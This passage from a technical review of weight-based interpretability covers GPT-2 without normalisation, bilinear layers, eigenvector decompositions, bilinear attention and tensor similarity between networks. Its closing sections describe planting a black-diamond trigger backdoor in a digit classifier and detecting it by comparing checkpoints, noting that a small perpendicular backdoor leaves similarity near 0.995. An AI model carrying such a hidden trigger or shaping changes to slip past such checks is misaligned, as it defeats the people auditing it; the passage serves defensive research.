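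| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The differences are small, but more training did not remove them. On The Pile, a broader collection of texts, the average loss of the XL model without normalisation was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median barely changed, so the high average comes from a few sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident. The other sizes are also overconfident, but less so. In the original GPT-2 Medium, some units in the last feed-forward layer adjust the model's confidence through the final normalisation, and without the division they have no effect.

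Removing normalisation makes the right factor of ℒ a fixed multiple of the identity matrix, so all of ℒ comes from the weights. The benefit is largest for direct paths from a head to the output. Researchers usually estimate a head's direct effect on the scores by freezing σ. In the original GPT-2 Small, this estimate differed from the effect of removing the head's output by 49% on average, compared with exactly 0% in the model without normalisation (Baroni et al.).

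Paths through later layers didn't benefit in the same way. Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching, which uses derivatives to predict the effect of replacing an activation inside the network. Removing normalisation did not make its predictions more accurate, although many researchers had blamed normalisation for the errors. The errors probably come from the softmax and the activation functions.

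The modified models also differ from the originals. In the original GPT-2 Medium, for instance, the first token's vector grows to almost ten times the length of the others, while without normalisation it stays about the same length. Baroni and colleagues therefore advise caution in using the modified models as stand-ins for the originals. They left more recent model families to future work.

### Are the layers nearly linear anyway?

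If each layer were almost linear in practice, the nonlinear steps might not matter much, and one could approximate each layer with a matrix and multiply the matrices. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) reports linearity scores of about 0.99 between adjacent layers in GPT, Llama, OPT and other models that predict the next token.

They recorded the token vectors before and after a layer, as the rows of two matrices, then centred each matrix and scaled it to norm 1. With X̃ and Ỹ for the results, the score is

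1 − min_A ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²

where A ranges over all D × D matrices. The best A comes from a fit to recorded activations, so it isn't a product of the layer's weights, and finding it requires running the model on many texts.

The skip connection explains much of the high score. A layer's output is Y = X + F, where F is everything the layer adds. Setting A to a multiple of the identity gives an error of at most ‖F‖²/‖Y‖² (with X, Y and F centred). If F has a tenth of the norm of Y, the score is at least 0.99 whatever function produced F, even if F is random noise.

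Attention's main function is to move information between tokens, but the matrix A acts on each token separately and cannot do this. Taken at face value, a near-perfect fit would therefore mean that attention hardly matters. This is another sign that the score measures how little a layer changes the stream.

Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge the role of the skip connection. They found that each layer adds little compared with the size of the residual stream, and that the linearity score drops considerably when they subtract the layer's input from its output. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) reports a related result for BERT, where the best linear fit to the feed-forward contributions left 30 to 60% of their variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

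Small changes also add up over many layers. In OPT-1.3B, the error of the linear fit is far larger for a few tokens than for the rest, and Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that these rare cases strongly influence the model's behaviour. They could remove some of the most linear layers, or replace them with fitted matrices, without much loss of performance, so the approximation is useful for making models smaller. It is less useful for reading a network's input-output map, because the fitted matrix works best where the layer does little and can fail on the few tokens for which the layer does something unusual.

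## Bilinear layers, whose whole computation is a fixed tensor

The activation function is the main reason why nobody can multiply weights straight through a feed-forward layer. One response is to train networks that don't have one. SwiGLU, the two-branch layer in Llama 3 and many other current models, sends only one of its branches through a nonlinear function. Without that function, the layer becomes a bilinear layer:

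F(x) = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

Here x is one token's vector and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In this section, L, R and D are weight matrices, and lowercase d is the number of channels. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, pointed out that a bilinear layer is nonlinear but equivalent to a fixed third-order tensor.

### Two copies of the input

Writing out channel c of the output gives

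F(x)_c = Σ_j Σ_k ℬ_cjk x_j x_k, where ℬ_cjk = Σ_h D_ch L_hj R_hk

and h runs over the hidden units. The tensor ℬ contains nothing but weights, and the formula is exact for every x.

The layer is linear in x ⊗ x, the list of all products of two channels, but not in x, since doubling x quadruples the output. If x has two channels, this list is (x₁², x₁x₂, x₂x₁, x₂²). Unfolding ℬ gives a d × d² matrix that multiplies the list. So the table originally hoped for does exist for this layer, but each column stands for a pair of channels.

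With 768 channels and 2,048 hidden units, ℬ has about 453 million entries, while L, R and D together have 4.7 million. It is therefore better to keep the factors and compute only the slices needed, as with the frozen operator.

Sharkey compares the gates in bilinear and ordinary layers. In an ordinary layer, the gate φ(z)/z is known only after the activation is computed. In a bilinear layer, the gate on Rx is Lx, which is linear in the input. If the input is a sum of features, the output is therefore a sum of terms with two features each, and adding a third feature adds new terms without changing the old ones. The ReLU unit of the running example has no such formula, because its threshold applies to the sum of its inputs.

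Without biases, a bilinear layer's output contains only products of two channels and no linear terms. Appending a constant 1 to x adds linear terms, because the product of 1 and a channel is the channel itself. For example, the sentiment score from earlier, s = 2g − 4ng, where n and g indicate "not" and "good", factors as g · (2 − 4n). One hidden unit can therefore compute it from the vector (1, n, g), with L computing g and R computing 2 − 4n. The −4 can now be read from the weights, whereas measuring it by masking took four runs. A feed-forward layer processes each token separately, so attention must first bring information about both words into the same vector.

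### Interaction matrices and their eigenvectors

Usually the analyst cares about one output direction u, such as the unembedding vector of a word. The output along u is

uᵀF(x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Lᵀ diag(Dᵀu) R

and Q is the interaction matrix for u. Its entry Q_jk is the coefficient of x_j x_k.

Like any square matrix, Q is the sum of a symmetric part, (Q + Qᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, A = (Q − Qᵀ)/2. The antisymmetric part has no effect on the output. The number xᵀAx equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx, so it is zero. In terms of entries, x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number, so only the sum Q₁₂ + Q₂₁ matters. As Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note, two bilinear layers with different L and R compute the same function if their Q matrices have the same symmetric parts. Swapping L and R is the simplest example.

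A real symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_i and perpendicular eigenvectors v_i of length 1, so with Q in its symmetric form

xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x)²

For 768 channels, this replaces up to 295,296 coefficients for pairs with at most 768 squares, and there are no cross-terms between them.

The function x₁x₂ is a bilinear layer with one hidden unit. Its interaction matrix is [[0,1],[0,0]], and the symmetric part is [[0,½],[½,0]]. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors (1,1)/√2 and (1,−1)/√2, so

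x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

At (2,3) this is (25 − 1)/4 = 6, and at (2.2,3.3) it is (30.25 − 1.21)/4 = 7.26, also correct. The frozen maps for this function needed some convention for dividing the 6 between x₁ and x₂, but no division is needed here because the coefficient is attached to the pair.

The example also shows a weakness of eigenvectors. The unit multiplies x₁ by x₂, but its eigendecomposition expresses that product as a difference of two squares, which is equally exact but harder to read.

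### Eigenvectors in image classifiers

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues tested this decomposition on trained networks in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (ICLR 2025). Their first models classify images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Each model has a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output layer. For each class, they took the output weights as u, computed the eigenvectors of Q, and mapped them back through the embedding to view them as images.

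The leading eigenvector for a digit looks like a typical stroke or sometimes the whole digit. The first two positive eigenvectors for 5 detect its top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom curve. Some negative eigenvectors respond to shapes that are evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. The eigenvectors for clothing detect edges, such as those around the gap between trouser legs.

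The leading eigenvectors of models trained from different random starting points had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on model size (1 means the same direction). Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by a reported 0.01%. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), found a loss of under 1% with ten eigenvectors per digit.

How readable the images are depends on training. When the model is trained without added noise, the eigenvectors have large weights on pixels at the edge of the picture, which are rarely active in any digit. These weights are a sign of overfitting that one can see without running the model, and training with noise removed them.

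Each eigenvector contributes through the square of its dot product with the input, so an image and its negative activate it equally. One eigenvector can therefore represent two different patterns, one in its positive pixels and one in its negative pixels. The 2024 paper found this for the digit 1, where a single eigenvector covers two slants. It predicts that the problem will be worse in language models, where each feature is active on few inputs. If every digit occupied only one quadrant of the image, one eigenvector could hold four unrelated patterns.

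A harder check uses a network trained on labels from a known rule. In a 2023 challenge, Stephen Casper asked participants to work out how a network labelled MNIST images. The rule was to label an image "true" if it resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same labels and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" outputs. One eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector was the picture of the 1 used in the rule.

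This is a success for weights-only analysis, since earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. But the task suits the method unusually well, because similarity to a picture or its negative is almost a square by definition, and the bilinear layer computes squares. The decomposition also doesn't apply to the original network, so Pearce and colleagues solved the puzzle for a replacement they had trained. They also needed biases, because the rule includes a threshold.

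They also used eigenvectors to make the digit classifier fail, by computing masks from the weights alone that push the model towards a chosen digit when added to any image. Adding an eigenvector itself would also excite the eigenvectors of other digits, because they overlap. They therefore used rows of a pseudoinverse as masks, each of which has an inner product of 1 with one eigenvector and 0 with the others in the set. The masks reduced accuracy considerably more than randomly shuffled copies, and the errors shifted towards the chosen digit. In a model trained without noise, masks confined to the rarely used pixels at the edge also worked. These results are better evidence than the readable images, because they confirm predictions made from the weights about untried inputs.

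All of this requires a meaningful output direction. Without one, an analyst can find directions by applying a singular value decomposition to the unfolded tensor. On MNIST, the most important direction separated digits with a vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, mainly 5.

### A negation circuit in a language model

In a deep language model, useful output directions for a middle layer are hard to find because the layer's output goes to later layers and not directly to the vocabulary. Pearce and colleagues took both the input and output directions from sparse dictionaries, which are sets of feature directions they had trained on recorded activations. They computed the interactions between features from the weights, but finding the features required running the model on text, so this part of the study is not a weights-only analysis.

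The model has six layers and about 33 million parameters, and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. It uses ordinary softmax attention. Each dictionary has four times as many features as the model has channels, with 30 active at a time. For an output feature with direction u, the interaction between input features p and q is pᵀQq, which can be calculated for every pair.

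They describe in detail one circuit, which they say they picked by hand. An output feature in layer 4 is active on words such as "not" and "never", and raises the scores of positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its largest interactions are between input features for negation and input features that promote negative words. Neither kind interacts much with itself, so the output feature needs both. If the story has made "bad" likely and the current word is "not", the layer raises the score of "good".

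This is x₁x₂ again, with sentiment and negation as the two factors. The interaction matrix has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so the two squared terms cancel. A sentiment feature together with a negation feature mostly activates the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue.

When the output feature is active, the two eigenvectors alone predict its strength with a correlation of 0.76, which leaves about 42% of the variance unexplained. Computing the strength exactly would require all the other eigenvectors as well.

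To see whether this case is typical, Pearce and colleagues approximated many output features in this model and in two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters. Approximations using one eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the actual activations on inputs where the feature was active. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. The researchers conclude that the interactions behind strong activations are low-rank, which would make them easier to interpret.

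That conclusion depends on the dictionaries. For one layer of the largest model, Pearce and colleagues trained five dictionaries, each for twice as long as the last. The mean correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the dictionaries' reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15 and the language model's weights stayed the same. Longer training may find better features, as they suggest, but someone who had stopped early would have concluded that the same layer was not low-rank.

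Another limit is that eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix have to be perpendicular, and there is no reason to expect the meaningful directions to be. Pearce and colleagues expect this to matter most where many eigenvalues are large. Someone replying in the online discussion of the paper by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues reports the same difficulty with decompositions of several layers.

### From channels to tokens

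The negation circuit connects features within one token's vector. Finding out which words supplied those features requires including attention. Sharkey worked out the formula for a model with one attention layer and one bilinear layer.

The feed-forward layer receives the token's own embedding plus what the attention heads have moved to that token. Since the layer multiplies two copies of this sum, expanding the product gives one term for each pair of paths. Twelve heads and the skip connection make 13 paths, so there are 13² = 169 pairs. If head g brings content from token j and head h brings content from token k, their interaction at token i is A_g[i,j] · A_h[i,k] times a table that depends only on the weights.

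Sharkey's formula includes terms that multiply one token's vector by another's, which the frozen operator lacked. It extends Elhage and colleagues' path expansion, which they had restricted to models without feed-forward layers, to models with bilinear ones. But the attention patterns still come from a softmax, so their values require a forward pass. The formula also leaves out normalisation.

### Attention without a softmax

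Bilinear attention removes the softmax. Each head has two QK matrices, G₁ and G₂, and multiplies the two resulting scores:

A_ij = (x_iᵀ G₁ x_j)(x_iᵀ G₂ x_j)

The causal mask still sets the entries for later tokens to zero. The usual method of encoding position rotates the vectors by fixed angles, which is also compatible with this scheme. The head then sums the vectors x_j with these weights and applies its OV matrix, as before.

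Each A_ij contains two copies of x_i and two of x_j, and the moved content adds a third copy of x_j. The output is therefore a degree-5 polynomial in the input, so a fixed tensor acting on five copies of the vectorised input can represent the layer.

With bilinear attention, one could also read the strength of a skip-trigram from the weights of a one-layer model, and not just which skip-trigram the head prefers. In the earlier softmax example, the attention to "keep" depended on how many other tokens shared the attention. In bilinear attention, if the two scores for "keep" are 3 and 2, its weight is 6 regardless of what else is in the text.

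However, the attention weights no longer sum to one and can be negative. The pattern is also less flexible. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, notes that a softmax pattern can have full rank, while the rank of a bilinear pattern is limited. Multiplying two matrices of rank 64 entry by entry gives a matrix of rank at most 64² = 4,096, so before masking, the limit matters only for texts longer than 4,096 tokens.

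The same structure permits a faster calculation for long texts. Without a softmax, one can change the order of the multiplications so that the cost grows in proportion to the text's length instead of its square. The price is a cost that grows with the cube of the head's width. For a width of 128, the leading terms break even at 128² = 16,384 tokens. (Riggs gives 1,600, apparently a slip.)

### Does normalisation fit?

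Polynomial layers need control over the size of their inputs. In a plain stack of bilinear layers, doubling the input multiplies the output by 4 after one layer, by 16 after two, and by 2¹⁰²⁴ after ten. The models Riggs trained therefore use RMSNorm, which divides each token's vector by the square root of its mean squared entry. In a comment under his post, he says that one can also treat RMSNorm as a tensor network, and refers to an explanation that had not yet appeared.

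No fixed tensor acting on finitely many copies of x can reproduce RMSNorm. Such a tensor computes a polynomial in x, and every non-constant polynomial grows without limit, while the output of RMSNorm, apart from the learned factors, never exceeds √d in any channel.

There is a weaker sense in which the claim works. Let r be the number that RMSNorm divides by, so that r² = xᵀx/d plus the usual tiny constant. A bilinear layer without biases multiplies two copies of its input, so it divides by r twice:

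F(x/r) = F(x)/r²

The square root disappears, leaving one quadratic polynomial divided by another. For the function x₁x₂ at (3, 4), the mean of the squared entries, r², is 12.5, so the result is 12/12.5 = 0.96. Applying RMSNorm first gives the vector (0.849, 1.131), and the product of its entries is also 0.96.

This still holds with a skip connection. Adding x gives (r²x + F(x))/r², and the next RMSNorm removes the common factor 1/r² because its output doesn't depend on the length of its input, apart from the effect of the tiny constant. The result of a network with only bilinear layers, skip connections and RMSNorm is therefore always a polynomial divided by one positive number, which can't change which class gets the highest score. The skip connection raises the polynomial's degree after the first layer from two to three.

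The argument fails for attention, because attention sums vectors from different tokens and each token has its own r. In bilinear attention, token j appears three times, so its contribution carries a factor 1/r_j³. The odd power leaves a square root, and the factors can't be moved outside the sum because they differ between tokens. Biases cause a similar problem, because they produce terms with only one copy of x, which are divided by r only once.

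More accurately, the weights fix the tensors, and the input determines one extra scale per token at each normalisation. These scales are far fewer than the gates and attention patterns of a standard transformer, but computing them requires a forward pass. Riggs's models also normalise the queries and keys, which he acknowledges makes a small portion of the model something other than a tensor network.

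Fine-tuning removed normalisation from GPT-2, as described earlier, and might also remove it from bilinear models. That result may not carry over, however, because the outputs of GPT-2's feed-forward layers grow roughly in proportion to the input, while those of bilinear layers grow with the square of the input. The 2024 paper reports that early experiments incorporating normalisation into the eigenvector method gave similar results, but these experiments used small image classifiers without attention.

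### What the replacement costs

An architecture that is easy to analyse is of limited use if it performs badly. Shazeer (2020) made the first relevant comparison while looking for better performance. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* tested several replacements for the feed-forward layers of a transformer with twelve encoder and twelve decoder layers. One was the bilinear layer, which Dauphin and colleagues had suggested in 2016 and attributed to 2007 work by Mnih and Hinton. Bilinear layers and SwiGLU, another of the replacements, have three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer reduced their hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count and computation equal.

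The models learned to fill in missing stretches of text. Shazeer then fine-tuned them on two collections of language-understanding tasks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset:

| Feed-forward layer | Loss after pre-training | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 | 83.18 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 | 83.82 |
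| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 | 83.42 |

Bilinear layers reached a lower pre-training loss than ReLU layers and came close to SwiGLU. The differences after fine-tuning are noisy, with one run per model. Attention and normalisation were unchanged.

Pearce and colleagues found a similarly small gap on TinyStories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to reach a loss of 1.337. The bilinear layers ran faster, so with equal training time the losses were 1.337 and 1.336.

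They also converted an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, TinyLlama. Its Swish function is x · sigmoid(βx) with β = 1, and at β = 0 it becomes x/2, which is linear. They lowered β gradually over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training with the original function, and the gap was still shrinking. The extra training used about 0.013% as many tokens as TinyLlama's original 3 trillion, but they tried only one schedule.

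Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text, combining SwiGLU or bilinear layers with softmax or bilinear attention, and compared how soon they reached a loss of 3.0. The choice of feed-forward layer made almost no difference. The model with both bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4% more batches.

Riggs lists most of the comparison's weak points himself. Bilinear attention had 10% more parameters because of its second set of queries and keys. Softmax attention ran much faster because of optimised software, but he treated the two as equally fast per step. In smaller models, the tensor variants did much worse. He attributes this to training settings that others had tuned for softmax attention at that size, which is plausible but untested.

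He estimated that the attention variant was overall between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. He has since called 90% of a normal transformer's efficiency a conservative figure, although his earlier range extends below it. These are personal judgements based on a few runs. No bilinear model trained from scratch in these comparisons had more than about 500 million parameters, and Riggs has not measured how the gap changes with scale.

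## Composing bilinear layers and comparing whole networks from their weights

Suppose one bilinear layer turns (x₁, x₂) into y₁ = x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₁², and the next layer multiplies y₁ by y₂. Substituting the formulas for y₁ and y₂ shows that the output is x₁³x₂ for every input. At (2, 3), the first layer computes 6 and 4, and the second multiplies them to get 24, which equals 2³ · 3.

Any stack of bilinear layers defines a polynomial in this way, and the polynomial's coefficients are sums of products of weights. The global tensor is the array of these coefficients.

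The problem with the global tensor is its size. Bilinear attention computes a polynomial of degree 5, and a bilinear feed-forward layer doubles the degree of its input, so a block with both has degree 10. Skip connections add lower-degree terms, so the block has terms of degree 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10. Degrees multiply from block to block, so twelve blocks reach degree 10¹². For a text of 128 tokens with 768 channels each, the number of entries in the global tensor would have about five trillion digits.

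Working through the polynomial term by term is therefore impractical for deep networks. A commenter on *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* says that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran similar experiments in 2022 but did not publish them. Riggs believes they split ordinary networks into terms of different order. He expects this approach to fail on tensor transformers too, because the number of terms grows exponentially.

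### Storing the tensor as a tree

A tensor network represents the tensor without writing it out. *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025) describes it as a graph whose nodes are small tensors and whose edges are contractions. For a stack of bilinear layers, the graph is a tree with the output at its root. Each layer takes two copies of the output of the layer below, so with three layers the tree contains one copy of the third layer's tensor, two of the second's, four of the first's and eight of the input.

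All copies of a layer are identical, so each layer needs to be stored only once. Storage therefore grows in proportion to depth, while the order of the global tensor grows exponentially. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer network of this kind to recognise digits in SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. With 1,024 grey pixels and a constant as input and ten classes as output, the global tensor has about 10²⁵ entries, all determined by fewer than a million weights.

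One can still look up any single entry of the global tensor by feeding the chosen pixels into the leaves of the tree, but one can't list all the entries and search for the large ones. The useful properties to compute are therefore those one can get from the small tensors, and the most important is the inner product of two global tensors.

### Inner products, one layer at a time

The inner product of two tensors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, as for vectors. A hidden unit with input weights l and r computes (l·x)(r·x), and its tensor is l ⊗ r. The inner product with another unit's tensor l′ ⊗ r′ is (l·l′)(r·r′), which can be computed without writing out either tensor.

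Since swapping l and r doesn't change what a unit computes, the comparison should ignore such swaps. Averaging over the two orders gives

½ [(l·l′)(r·r′) + (l·r′)(r·l′)]

Two units can both compute x₁x₂, one with l = (1,0) and r = (0,1), the other with these vectors swapped. Comparing l with l′ and r with r′ gives 0, even though the units compute the same function. The averaged formula gives ½, which is also each unit's inner product with itself, so the cosine similarity is 1.

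For whole networks, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues apply this formula recursively. Let L, R and D be one network's weights in some layer and L′, R′ and D′ the other's. The Gram matrix G has one entry for every pair of channels, one from each network, and the entry is the inner product of the two tensors that compute these channels from the input. At the input G is the identity matrix. Each layer then updates it:

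G ← ½ D [(L G L′ᵀ) ⊙ (R G R′ᵀ) + (L G R′ᵀ) ⊙ (R G L′ᵀ)] D′ᵀ

After the last layer, the sum of the diagonal entries of G is the inner product of the two global tensors. (Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues omit the ½, which cancels when computing a cosine.) Each layer takes a few matrix multiplications, so a network with twice as many layers takes about twice as long, even though its global tensor is vastly larger.

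This calculation relies on ordinary addition and multiplication. Another commenter under Riggs's post suggested that tensor networks could include softmax and the usual activation functions if they used other operations, such as taking the maximum in place of adding and adding in place of multiplying. Riggs agreed that contraction would still work, but he wants to keep tools such as cosine similarity, which need ordinary addition and multiplication.

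### A canonical form for a stack of layers

The same kind of calculation can show which directions inside one network matter. As with W_V and W_O in an attention head, multiplying a layer's output by an invertible matrix leaves the global tensor unchanged if the next layer applies the inverse, so the tensor doesn't determine the hidden channels. Dooms and colleagues use this freedom to choose a standard set of directions at each connection between layers, ordered by their importance to the whole network.

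The method works from the input to the output, unfolding each layer's tensor into a wide matrix. It factors this matrix into a part with orthonormal rows (perpendicular and of length 1), which becomes the new layer, and a square remainder, which it moves into both inputs of the next layer. At the end, every layer has orthonormal rows except the unembedding, which holds everything left over from these factorisations.

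Then they work back from the output. At each connection they compute a Gram matrix by contracting the network with a copy of itself while leaving that connection open. The orthonormal layers below cancel, so this takes little computation. The eigenvectors of the matrix are the new directions, and each eigenvalue measures how much its direction contributes to the squared size of the global tensor. Truncation drops the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

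Analysing each layer separately can give a very different ranking. Suppose a layer produces two outputs of equal size and the next layer uses only one. A singular value decomposition of the first layer alone ranks both equally, while the Gram matrix gives the unused one an eigenvalue of zero.

In the three-layer SVHN model the difference is large. Each connection has 256 hidden dimensions, and the table gives the effective number in use, a count in which weak directions contribute little:

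| Connection | Each layer decomposed alone | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to output | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The model classifies about 85% of test images correctly. Dooms and colleagues could remove about 70% of its dimensions without reducing accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. They can also guarantee a limit on the error in the global tensor. In a network with three layers, the unfolded tree has 15 connections, so the relative error stays below 10% if each connection loses less than a fifteenth of 1% of the squared size. The printed condition squares the eigenvalues once more than it should, which makes it too lenient. The guarantee does not cover the loss, which Dooms and colleagues leave to future work. A small error averaged over the whole tensor can still be a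 large error on a particular image.

In this model's canonical form, about 90% of the weight in the first two layers' interaction matrices belongs to products with the constant input. Multiplying by a constant is linear, so these layers mostly add up patterns from the embedding, such as edge detectors and rough digit shapes. Most of the multiplication of one pattern by another happens in the third layer.

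Because of this, Dooms and colleagues could trace the third layer's eigenvectors for each digit back to the pixels through the linear parts of the earlier layers. As in the single-layer models of Pearce and colleagues, the leading eigenvectors usually look like typical digits, and the negative ones show strokes that count against a digit. For one image of a 3 that resembled a 9, a feature for 9 made the strongest positive contribution, but many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9 to slightly below the score for 3.

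The result is encouraging, but it comes from a network in which depth barely matters. A version with one bilinear layer reached 83.8%, less than two points below the three-layer model. ReLU networks were about two points better at each depth. If the first two layers are nearly linear, understanding the whole model isn't much harder than understanding one bilinear layer, which Pearce and colleagues had already done. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to have interactions across several layers that are harder to interpret.

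Keeping fewer directions also does not make the links between them sparse. With 100 directions at a connection, each output of the next layer can depend on 5,050 products of two directions. The procedure selects directions for their contribution to the global tensor, regardless of how many links they have. A participant in the online discussion of tensor similarity complains that the canonical form leaves fewer nodes but connects them so densely that later features are hard to explain in terms of earlier ones. Rotating the directions makes the links somewhat sparser, though the directions still have to be perpendicular.

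Size is a further constraint, because computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of channels and memory with the third. At 4,096 channels, a single unfolded layer would take up about 275 GB.

### Tensor similarity and its guarantee

Comparing two networks asks for less than explaining one, because it doesn't require meaningful directions. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define tensor similarity as the cosine between two global tensors S and T, after averaging over swaps in every layer:

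similarity = ⟨S, T⟩ / √(⟨S, S⟩ ⟨T, T⟩)

The value does not depend on how either network orders or scales its hidden units, because those choices cancel in the global tensor.

A similarity of 1 means that one tensor is a positive multiple of the other, so the two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. If they are classifiers, they agree on the class of every input, though their confidence may differ. Testing them on a finite number of inputs could not establish this without further assumptions.

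Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also state the converse, that networks with the same function have similarity 1. This is true for a single bilinear layer, but not always for several. For example, one network can compute x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ and then multiply them, while another computes x₁x₃ and x₂x₄ and multiplies those. Both output x₁x₂x₃x₄. But the matrices for x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ share no nonzero entries with those for x₁x₃ and x₂x₄, so the Gram matrix is zero after the first layer and the similarity is 0.

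This happens because swaps within each layer do not produce every ordering of the four copies of the input. Averaging over every ordering would give the two networks the same tensor, but it would destroy the tree structure that makes the calculation possible. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they average only over reorderings that preserve the tree. For deep networks, a low similarity may therefore mean that the functions differ, or only that the networks group the same products differently.

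Two networks whose similarity is slightly below 1 can also give different answers on some inputs. If fine-tuning adds a backdoor whose tensor is perpendicular to the original network's and has a tenth of its norm, the similarity between the original and fine-tuned networks is still 0.995. But an image with the trigger can activate the backdoor strongly enough to change the answer.

### Agreement on random inputs

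Tensor similarity is related to a comparison of outputs. Imagine feeding both networks Gaussian noise, in which every input channel is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. For two bilinear layers with one output each, no biases, and symmetric interaction matrices P and Q, the expected product of the outputs is

E[(xᵀPx)(xᵀQx)] = 2 tr(PQ) + tr(P) tr(Q)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. The term tr(PQ) is the inner product of P and Q, the numerator of tensor similarity. The other term comes from pairing a network's input copies with each other.

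The functions x₁² and x₂² show why the extra term matters. Their interaction matrices share no nonzero entry, so their tensor similarity is 0. But both outputs are never negative, and the cosine of the outputs on Gaussian noise is 1/3.

For polynomials of higher degree, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues derive a sum of such terms and use it to define a Gaussian version of the similarity, which equals the expected agreement exactly. The plain inner product covers only the pairings that match every input copy of one network with a copy from the other. These are two thirds of all pairings at degree 2, 23% at degree 4 and 0.6% at degree 10. The remaining terms depend on traces that can be close to zero, so they may be small in trained networks, but this isn't guaranteed. In their online summary, they call the efficient calculation a very tight approximation, but whether it is depends on the network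 and needs testing.

The researchers ran one such test on single-layer networks that had to find the position of the second-highest of four numbers. They trained five networks on each of nine input distributions and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the outputs at 14 points in training. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for eight of the distributions, only one of which was the standard Gaussian. It fell to 0.61 when the fourth number was always −10. That number is practically never the second-highest, so many of the weights had no effect on the answer but still contributed to the tensor.

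The networks take only four input numbers, so this is weak evidence about language models. They also couldn't solve the task properly on the six distributions that are symmetric around zero, because a bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x. Most of those networks got stuck at around 50% accuracy.

### The backdoor test

The most practical test concerns a hidden behaviour. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier with one bilinear layer on SVHN, then continued training with some images that had a black diamond added in the top right corner and were labelled 9. Afterwards the model classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%, so the usual accuracy check would have missed the attack.

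They compared checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from before and after the attack. The separation in the table is the average similarity between checkpoints from the same period minus the average similarity between checkpoints from different periods. A higher value means that the measure distinguishes the periods more clearly.

| What they compared | Separation | What one has to know |
|---|---|---|
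| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 | ordinary data |
| Raw weights | 0.15 | nothing |
| Global tensor | 0.24 | nothing |
| The tensor's slice for class 9 | 0.43 | the target class |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 | the trigger |

The tensor does better than raw weights and much better than clean outputs. Testing the trigger directly works best, but a defender usually doesn't have it. According to the online summary, going straight to class 9 would be cheating. Since the tensor has a separate slice for each class, a defender could look for the slice that changed most. That would mostly identify class 9, with some change in class 4, perhaps because the digits look alike.

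A defender can infer from a separation of 0.24 that the function changed between two checkpoints. Ordinary fine-tuning changes it too, so the number alone doesn't prove an attack. The method also needs a trusted earlier version for comparison, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have.

### Forgetting, modular addition and a small language model

The forgetting test used the same kind of single-layer classifier. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues first trained it on the digits 0 to 4, then added one digit at a time up to 9. They continued training on the same data as a control, then removed 9 from the data and finally put it back. When they removed 9, the global tensor became similar to the one from before the model had learned 9. The slice for class 9 cleanly separated the stages with that digit from those without it. Raw weights and a standard measure of output similarity showed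 the same change only faintly.

They could also detect the digit using a second model, trained from a different random start on different images. They took the second model's tensor after it had learned 9 and subtracted its tensor from before, which isolated the change due to the new digit. The similarity between this difference and the original classifier fell when the classifier forgot 9 and rose when it relearned it. This is more impressive than comparing checkpoints from one training run, because two separately trained models need not use the same hidden units for the same purpose.

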